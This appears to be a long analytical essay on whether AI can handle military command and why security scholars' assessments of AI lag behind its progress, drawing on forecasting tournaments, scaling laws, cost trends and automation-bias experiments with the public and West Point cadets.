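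Goldfarb thinks nothing fundamental has changed with the newer models. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argue that tools which write and draw are still making predictions and still depend on good data and human judgment. This description is defensible if prediction means filling in missing information, which can include a missing paragraph. But if the term covers both finishing a sentence and proving a theorem, it does not help identify which tasks a machine cannot do. Little in Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument depends on the term, because they attribute the limits to the data and goals of particular tasks, which can stay the same when the machine improves.

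### Proofs, forecasts and explanations

A system that learned by induction can also do deduction. Mathematics shows this most clearly, because every step of a finished proof is deductive. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents started with a known result and a rough outline of why it holds. Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

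In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The statement implies that computing the permanent, a number calculated from a table of numbers, takes an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications as the table grows. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The models can't have copied a proof from their training text, because nobody had found one.

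Searching for a proof also involves something close to abduction. A mathematician starts from the desired result and asks which intermediate statement would, if true, lead to it. Most of these guesses fail. A model with a proof checker can make thousands of them and quickly discard the bad ones, which the commander at the river can't do.

Forecasting resembles war more closely, because in both the evidence is incomplete and events are often unlike earlier ones. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) separately compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical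 tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

These results would be surprising if machine learning could only extend past patterns in the simple way that the count of radio silences does. They are weaker evidence about command, because in a forecasting contest somebody else has chosen the question and listed the possible answers, and no adversary changes plans to defeat the forecaster. Contests also involve prediction without judgment, so Goldfarb and Lindsay's framework would lead one to expect rapid progress there.

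There is less direct evidence on abduction, although it matters a good deal to armed forces. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published by the CIA, calls abduction the most commonly used kind of inference in intelligence. Machines incapable of it would be of little use to analysts. But a current language model, given the silent radios, the departing trucks and the extra campfires, can easily suggest a disguised withdrawal. The model may have got the idea, as a Norland officer might, from accounts of George Washington, whose army slipped away from Trenton in January 1777 while a few men kept the fires burning.

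Abduction involves both thinking of explanations and picking the best one, and models seem to be worse at picking when nothing checks their choice. For *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. One would expect this if AI had made hypotheses easier to produce than to test, but the survey can't establish that AI was the cause.

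*TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests more directly whether models choose well, by asking them to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test that November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The set is small, and experts evidently disagree too. Still, the failure is striking in models released around the same time as the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

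Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Training on checkable results probably explains much of this gap. A program can check a million attempted proofs, but nobody can rerun a military campaign to find out whether another plan would have worked. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College, makes a similar distinction among military uses of AI. It finds that asking whether a system is reliable works reasonably well for systems that classify objects or summarize information, but less well for those that generate plans or predict what an enemy will do.

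Hunter and Bowen may be right that AI would make a poor general today, but the lack of feedback in a mostly open-ended task like command is a better reason than the logic of induction. A realistic enough wargame could remove that obstacle by scoring a model's plans, much as a proof checker tests its proofs. Some engineers already work along these lines. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of systems that learn from rewards, treats the fog of war as partial observability, meaning that the system must act while some facts are hidden. The main difficulty is simulating an enemy that behaves like a real one. For now, even basic skills are uncertain. A trial with army staff officers found language models unreliable at calculation and geography, according to Military Strategy Magazine.

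### Goals, data and enemies

Three of Goldfarb and Lindsay's points depend little or not at all on how good models get at reasoning. One is that somebody has to choose the goals. Given a commander's past orders, a model might estimate quite accurately how the commander would weigh a fishing crew against a landing craft, but a state would still have to decide whose preferences count and who is responsible for the result.

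If a model can supply most of the judgments a commander would have made, it reduces the need for human judgment as well as human prediction. People would keep the authority to set goals but make far fewer of the decisions that follow from them. Goldfarb and Lindsay allowed for automation where someone can define the goals precisely in advance, but they did not expect a machine that could often work out from a loosely worded order what its author would want.

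Their point about data has a firmer basis. Years of film of peacetime fishing boats won't help Norland much if the real fishermen stay at home during the war and Sudland puts soldiers in their boats. A model that reasons better may detect that the film is out of date, but it has no access to what no sensor has recorded. In *The Fog of AI War*, Csernatoni (2026) calls this uncertainty irreducible and writes that AI was supposed to be the technology that finally removed it. We can learn little about this problem from mathematics, because a proof doesn't depend on new information from the battlefield.

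Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote that if AI gets good at solving a problem, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem. The adversary might use tactics that the training data don't contain, corrupt the data, or present targets that no one can attack without causing a scandal. They concluded that wars with AI could become longer and less decisive, whereas many others expected faster wars.

Hunter and Bowen cite a small demonstration from Go. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, reportedly beat one of the best Go programs in 14 of 15 games. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while distracting it in other parts of the board, a plan that a human opponent would probably have noticed. The program had played millions of games, but hardly any against someone who played so strangely. Another computer program had found the weakness, though, so the example is only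 partly evidence of a human advantage.

Even if judgment becomes more valuable, armed forces may not supply more of it. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was working to keep users of its AI tools sharp. A former senior officer told the publication that, about two weeks into a conflict, commanders exhaust their target lists and start demanding more targets. Under such pressure, the 90 percent rule for boats is attractive because it saves time. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that turning complicated assessments into numerical thresholds can narrow human judgment and push commanders toward the machine's choice. The economics of bread and butter explains why a navy should want better judgment, but doesn't ensure that the navy will train anyone to exercise it.

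### Where the argument from induction came from

Hunter and Bowen mistakenly inferred a permanent limit on what trained systems can do from a description of how those systems learn. Because the mistake concerns machine learning, their article is a good place to look for the effects of limited technical literacy.

The submission date, November 2022, explains part of it, because few people outside the field had then used a language model that could hold a conversation, let alone prove a theorem. But Hunter and Bowen have kept to their position as models have improved. The listing for a July 2024 interview, Faculti's *Artificial Intelligence, command decisions, and kitsch visions of war* (2024), repeats the original thesis almost word for word. The notes for a later podcast, Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, list among its topics both "the very real military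 uses of AI" and the remark "They don't even have an animal's intelligence". In a sense they were right not to drop the argument because of better models. If the limit were logical, no improvement in models would count against it.

The argument also had a technical source. In their acknowledgments, Hunter and Bowen credit *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a book by the programmer and philosopher Erik Larson, with the "initial spark" for the paper. In a note, they rely on Larson, as a former insider, for the claim that no known research could lead to general AI. Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (2021), a favorable review, credits the book with the point that people must painstakingly program whatever computers "know". That is true of hand-written rules but not of a model that learns from text. Knowing more about machine learning might have made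 Hunter and Bowen suspicious of the book, though Larson's own technical knowledge evidently did not stop him from writing it.

Other people with technical training have been more careful about this kind of claim. William Rapaport, who works in both computer science and philosophy, examined a book that claimed to show that AGI cannot succeed. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he concluded that the book had shown only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. The same distinction would have helped Hunter and Bowen, though it draws on philosophy as much as on engineering.

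Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, shares their hostility to generative AI in targeting, but for a different reason. She considers it a flawed technology that fabricates outputs and is often only about 50 percent accurate. This figure can't apply to every model and task, and it may go out of date quickly. But anyone can check it by running a current model on a targeting problem with known answers, and a good enough result would refute it.

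Goldfarb worked with AI companies as chief data scientist of a program for science-based start-ups, which may have taught both Goldfarb and Lindsay to ask what data a task provides before asking what a machine can do with it. Their later statements have changed in emphasis more than in substance. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) acknowledged that AI suddenly seemed to be mastering "consummately human pursuits" such as creative writing and software design, but still directed readers to the institutions that would use it. In 2026 Lindsay told a radio podcast that decision-support systems were "where the real action is", according to Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026). Lindsay meant the "boring back office stuff", which includes intelligence analysis and operational planning, the two tasks that Goldfarb and Lindsay had assigned to people and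 machines together in their 2020 essay.

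## How assessments fall behind, and whether AI experts foresaw more

Even a scholar without a faulty theory of learning like Hunter and Bowen's can misjudge AI by describing a system correctly and then treating the description as a forecast. Suppose someone at Norland's naval college gives a language model ten convoy problems in March, and it solves two. That record will always be true, but in the finished article it becomes "language models cannot plan convoys", without the date, the name of the model or the fact that the model had no route-planning program to work with. A reader who finds the article two years later will naturally apply the claim to whatever model the navy has by then. The scholar may understand machine learning well, but the article lacks an estimate of how long the result will last.

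### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws are the obvious place to look for such an estimate. In its simplest form, a scaling law is

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's error, C is the computing power that goes into training it, and a and b are positive numbers that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs. Similar formulas relate the error to the number of parameters and the amount of data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put b at about 0.05 for computing power. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent, and a thousand times as much cuts it by about 29 percent. The pattern is regular enough that a company can estimate a model's error before paying to train it.

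But L is only the model's error at its training task, averaged over a vast range of text. For a language model, that task is predicting the next word, and very few words depend on any particular skill. A model that learns to multiply speed by time will do better on sentences about ships' voyages, but such sentences are so rare that the average error hardly changes. The curve therefore doesn't show when a model will learn to multiply, let alone plan a convoy.

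Test scores can also jump while the underlying ability improves gradually. Suppose a convoy plan has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right 70 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, about 3 percent of its plans will be sound. At 90 percent per step, about 35 percent will be sound, and at 97 percent, about 74 percent. Someone who tested only the weakest of these models would have had good reason to call it useless, and little reason to expect such a large improvement.

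The formula also leaves out better training text, later training on feedback, and the use of tools. The effect of any of these could surprise even a scholar who knows the scaling law well.

### How quickly results go out of date

Recent progress has been very fast. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many academic disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set of questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which account for some of the gain.

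The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and had people judge whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later Fable 5.2, running at high effort, reached 41.3 percent. A scholar's statement in late 2025 that AI agents failed at almost all paid freelance work would therefore have been correct when written but badly out of date a year later.

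Costs have changed even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. This matters to strategists because "too expensive to use widely" is a common reason for dismissing a capability.

Peer review alone takes a good part of a year. Hunter and Bowen's article, for example, appeared online just over nine months after the journal received it. At a 13-fold annual decline, the cost falls by a factor of 13^0.75, or about 6.8, in nine months. A planning job that costs $68 in model fees when an author submits an article would cost about $10 when the article comes out. The months of writing before submission and the years of citation afterwards would widen the gap.

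Prices don't all fall at the average rate, though. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 66 percent per quarter at first (about 25-fold over nine months), but 32 percent per quarter two years later (about 3-fold over nine months). In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a drop of more than 700-fold, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate. Other researchers' estimates also vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and another of only about 3-fold on a hard mathematics contest. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be paying for part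 of the decline.

The 13-fold rate should not be applied to older articles. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) sets out the main measurements in full, and they start in 2023. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available, so the rate is already uncertain for the months when Hunter and Bowen's article was under review. It has no bearing on a 2017 article about recognizing tanks in photographs. A 13-fold fall in price also does not mean that the best models are 13 times as capable.

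### GPT-3 and Diplomacy in the 2024 forum

The forum in *International Studies Review* illustrates the delay. Baele and colleagues published it on May 15, 2024, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4o and 14 months after GPT-4 became available. Its main examples of language models are GPT-3, from 2020, and Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021 and never released to the public.

Kenneth Payne's essay in the forum was partly out of date for this reason. He asked GPT-3 about the future of naval warfare and got an argument for submarines, then an answer that favored neither submarines nor surface ships. He fairly called the analysis superficial, but by 2024 GPT-3 was an old model. Payne was also unusually frank about changing his mind. He wrote that a year earlier he would have ended the essay by arguing that strategy needed a creative intelligence and an understanding of other minds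 that were beyond AI. Because of language models, he now thought machines might acquire something like both. He moved in the right direction, even though his evidence came from a weak model.

The old examples in Baele's essay on fake images and text did little harm, because his forecast allowed for progress and didn't depend on GPT-3 being the best model available. He expected that every kind of AI-generated content would eventually become impossible to tell from the real thing, and he thought flexible video software was imminent. OpenAI demonstrated Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, three months before the forum came out.

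The forum's treatment of Diplomacy errs in the opposite direction. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them together. A unit usually needs support from another to push out a defender, so players need allies to get far, which is why the game interests people who study international politics. In the manuscript of the forum's opening essay, Baele and Bukhari wrote that DeepMind had recently developed an "almost unbeatable" AI model for the game. Payne also listed Diplomacy among the games in which AI had beaten the best players.

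Both cite *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020), which doesn't support either claim. The DeepMind team worked on a version of the game without negotiation. Their program started by imitating human games. It then improved by sampling possible orders for a turn, estimating which would do best against the other players' likely moves, and learning to predict those orders. In tests against other programs, it clearly beat earlier ones. But the team wrote that even in this simpler version AIs were "far weaker than human players". They added that their agents "remain fairly exploitable", meaning that an opponent who studied them could find ways to beat them.

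Much better programs existed by the time the forum appeared, but Meta had built them. In November 2022 it announced Cicero, which negotiates with people in ordinary English. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once, which made it a strong player but not an almost unbeatable one. Another Meta program, Diplodocus, played the version of the game without negotiation and came first in a tournament with 62 human players. Payne's statement was therefore close to true of that version in 2024, although the paper he cited didn't show it. Baele and Bukhari's statement about DeepMind was wrong.

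Limited technical literacy may have contributed. Anthony and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their agents "convincingly outperform the previous state-of-the-art". In machine learning this normally refers to the best earlier program, but a newcomer could take it to mean the best player. This explanation is only a guess. Careful reading would have been enough to prevent the mistake, because the sentence about human players is in plain English near the start of the paper.

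### Forecasting contests

If scholars fell behind because they knew too little about machine learning, AI experts should have foreseen much more. Several contests have tested whether they did.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters competed for prize money. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, the best score at the start was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, and the actual score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57 percent and models reached about 68 percent. Both scores were far above the range the forecasters had considered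 likely.

The miss on MATH was so large partly because of luck. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But progress was also faster than forecasters had expected. Steinhardt had paid a well-regarded forecasting group for a separate forecast of the score in 2026, and Minerva's score, four years early, was around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

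On one of the four benchmarks, though, progress was somewhat slower than forecast. It tested whether models could recognize small images altered to fool them. Security scholars had often warned about this kind of brittleness, and their pessimism about it proved more accurate than their doubts about reasoning.

Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have predicted progress on MATH even less accurately than the forecasters did. He was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50 percent by 2025, and he believed he already expected faster progress than most researchers did. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This evidence is thin, as he admitted, because the researchers hadn't recorded any forecasts.

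Better evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four AI questions, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

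| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on every question, and on average gave the real outcomes about two and a half times as much probability, but the outcomes still surprised them. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and always guessing 50 percent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6 percent scores about 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent about 0.95, both far worse than a guess of 50 percent.

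The experts' advantage may also reflect specialists' general optimism about progress in their own fields, which would make their forecasts look better in fast-moving fields than in slow ones. On climate, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated, by more than superforecasters did, how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

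Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public did far worse than any of these groups. The nuclear specialists were the tournament's closest equivalent to security scholars, but the overall figure covers many subjects, so it can't show how they did on AI.

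Later forecasts have been closer, at least for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked 421 people, around the start of 2025, how well AI would do by the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Their median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 percent, and the best model reached 40.7 percent. They slightly overestimated how well AI would do at fixing software bugs.

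Their forecasts were wrong in areas that security scholars care about. They expected the best model to score 62 percent on professional cybersecurity problems, and it scored 82 percent. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Many respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had made the same mistake in a separate study, so expertise in biology evidently didn't help much either.

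### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have sometimes forecast well. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected progress to be slower or faster by a factor of 1.5.

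The total is uncertain because Levermore had to make subjective judgments about whether a task was done and counted only public results. It also combines errors that partly cancel out, since progress was faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding but slower in robotics and game playing. Security scholars who spent those years on armed robots and neglected language models had roughly the same expectations as the people building both.

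The researchers were much too cautious about mathematics. They gave an even chance that AI would be able to prove and generate theorems worthy of top journals within 50 years, or by 2066. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This early success doesn't refute the forecast, but if the experts had spread the 60 percent evenly over the 15 years, they would have given each year only about 4 percentage points.

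Researchers' views on broader questions have been unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents put an even chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The answers also depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of such machines gave a median of 40 years, but others asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30 percent.

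Specialists who follow AI full time also revise their forecasts, and not always in the same direction. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project pushed back their dates for AGI during 2025, and two of them brought theirs forward again in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions from mid-January of that year. By early March, the prediction of how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative.

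Scholars who consult experts therefore have to choose among them. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. If a security scholar relied on a single computer scientist, the date they got could have depended heavily on whom they asked.

### What more technical knowledge would have changed

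The tournament gives a rough idea of how much knowledge of AI might have helped. On the four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 percent, 15 percentage points higher than superforecasters did. Security scholars who knew as much as these experts, which is far more than technical literacy requires, would probably still have expected too little progress. The two groups shared most of the error, so ignorance of machine learning can explain only the smaller part of it.

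This comparison is limited because superforecasters are unusually good at forecasting, and a typical security scholar may have been less accurate. None of these contests scored security scholars separately on AI. But if scholars did worse than superforecasters, the extra error would have more to do with forecasting skill than with knowledge of machine learning, since most superforecasters are not AI experts either.

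Some of the experts' advantage also came from hearing about new results sooner. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt looked at the tournament's first round, which took place around the time Google announced Minerva. The superforecasters at first considered it very unlikely that any model would score above 55 percent on MATH by 2024, because they had missed Minerva's score of 50 percent. The AI experts may have known about it. After the second round, the superforecasters' forecasts were much higher. One participant later mentioned skipping the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. A scholar might get such early information from an acquaintance at OpenAI, but not from a course in machine learning.

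Effort and practice also mattered. In 2022 Steinhardt thought AI experts were worse than professional forecasters, but a year later he ranked the experts in the tournament above the superforecasters. He suspected this was partly because he had first judged experts by casual hallway conversations, whereas the tournament asked them for numbers and rewarded accuracy. The MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, close to the middle of the range in his own second forecast. He partly credited his practice at calibration, since most beginners make their ranges too narrow. Scholars' passing remarks about what AI will do in five years are much more like those hallway conversations than like tournament forecasts.

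Extending the current trend works surprisingly well as a forecasting method. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that did only this, and even the median of all forecasts wasn't clearly better. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which favored the formula. But the 2025 survey also supports extending the trend, since some of the people who underestimated progress on cybersecurity had instead reasoned from how hard the problems seemed.

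Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who followed AI closely, reviewed his own predictions in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). He gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse when he relied on conversations with a few bullish experts or on a vague sense of which research areas were "hot".

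Extending the trend on MATH would not have predicted Minerva's score, since there was hardly any trend to extend. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking instead at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after their introduction. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score had risen from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year, almost exactly the jump that later occurred on MATH. Anyone who had collected a dozen such histories would have known to forecast a wide range of scores. Telling which benchmarks are comparable takes only a little technical literacy.

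AI experts have no clear lead in the newest comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June. It asked when AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts, with a median answer of 2028 rather than 2030. The public said 2037.

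The institute also asked how long such tasks could be by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, the testing organization METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was most of the increase the experts expected by December.

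The panel's dates for AGI were much further off. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship with what people believed about risks over the rest of the century. The panel's underestimates of progress over the next few months are therefore weak grounds for moving these dates earlier, and the short-term record offers little help in deciding whose long-term dates to trust.

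## What experiments show about partial knowledge of AI

The forecasting contests compared people who work on AI with people who mostly don't. A security scholar who has read a primer or taken a short course falls between these groups, and isn't necessarily better off than one who knows nothing about AI. Someone who has learned what a technology can do but not how it fails might trust it more than a complete beginner. Two experiments looked for this pattern by giving people advice from an algorithm and then asking about their background in AI.

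People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Too much trust, or automation bias, contributed to two accidents in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft and killed three people. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though the machine is accurate enough to justify accepting it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own judgment.

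### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports the larger experiment, which tested 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds. In most of the test rounds, they then got a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

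Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of the algorithm, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as is warranted. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it.

The results roughly followed that pattern. With other characteristics held at their averages, respondents with the least AI background changed their answer after 20 percent of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with more background and fell to 16 percent at the top of the scale. The rise from 20 to 25 percent is small, about one extra change of mind for every four or five people who took the whole test. Skill at the task mattered at least as much. People who got every practice round right switched on the algorithm's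 advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right.

The evidence for the falling part of the curve is weaker than for the rising part, because few respondents had high AI background scores. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but the average score was 0.23, three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, and nobody scored much above 0.9. The published coefficients imply a switching rate of about 19 percent at a score of about 0.9, and the 16 percent figure appears to be a prediction for a perfect score.

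A bigger problem is that switching rates don't measure error. The algorithm was designed to be right in only about half of the rounds, however well tested the instructions made it sound. People with the most AI background switched about as often as people with the least, so calling one group calibrated and the other averse would require knowing which recommendations each group followed.

In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly when practicing the task, and at the answers they changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong after seeing the algorithm's advice. About 50 percent of these changes were improvements for those with the least AI background, and nearly 70 percent for those with the most. People who switch indiscriminately would be expected to improve their answers in about half of such changes. So AI background may well have helped people tell good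 advice from bad, at least if they were poor at the task themselves.

### What the score measured

Familiarity with AI and experience with it each made up two-fifths of the score, and knowledge made up the remaining fifth. Familiarity included having heard about AI from friends or in the news. Experience covered programming, using products such as translation apps, and knowing that those products contain AI. Someone could therefore score fairly well without being able to explain how a model learns. Familiarity also produced the largest swing of the three, with switching rising from 19 to 29 percent and then falling to 22 percent. For knowledge alone, the figures were 22, 25 and 16 percent.

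Two quiz questions measured respondents' knowledge of AI, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both completely right. One question asked them to tick every correct statement in a short list that included "Machine learning is a type of artificial intelligence". The other asked what types of AI there are, and the intended answer was evidently "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning". But these are ways of training machine learning models, and AI also includes programs that follow hand-written rules, so an expert could reasonably have picked "None of the above".

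Random guessing should have produced more than 25 perfect scores. If all three substantive statements in the first question counted as correct, a person ticking boxes at random would get that question right one time in eight. A person picking one of the five answers to the second question at random would be right one time in five. One person in 40, or about 225 people, would therefore get both right by chance. The questions probably confused people, including some who knew a fair amount, so the low number of perfect scores is poor evidence of how little the public understands AI.

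### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. All were taking its compulsory introductory course in international relations, and of the participants in the two studies they most closely resembled security scholars. The comparison group was the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets' average AI background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the comparison group, and 33 cadets (14 percent) answered both quiz questions correctly.

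It wasn't clear beforehand which group would do better. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might delegate too much to a machine. But West Point teaches all its cadets something about AI, and they have good reason to learn when to doubt equipment they may one day have to use.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer from the picture.

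| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of easier rounds where the algorithm was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | 44.4% | 45.1% |

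The 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures are more useful for measuring automation bias because they cover only rounds in which the advice was wrong. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The paper also reports how often people changed their answers for any reason. It gives 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public in one place, and 6.5 and 11.6 percent in another, without explaining the difference. The cadets switched less often in both sets of figures, but that alone doesn't show that they had better judgment.

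Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is doubtful. Their count of rejected right advice almost certainly includes rounds where the person had already given the right answer and the algorithm agreed, so there was nothing to change. The algorithm was right in about half of the rounds, so the 45 percent of all rounds counted as rejections of right advice is about nine-tenths of those in which it was right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

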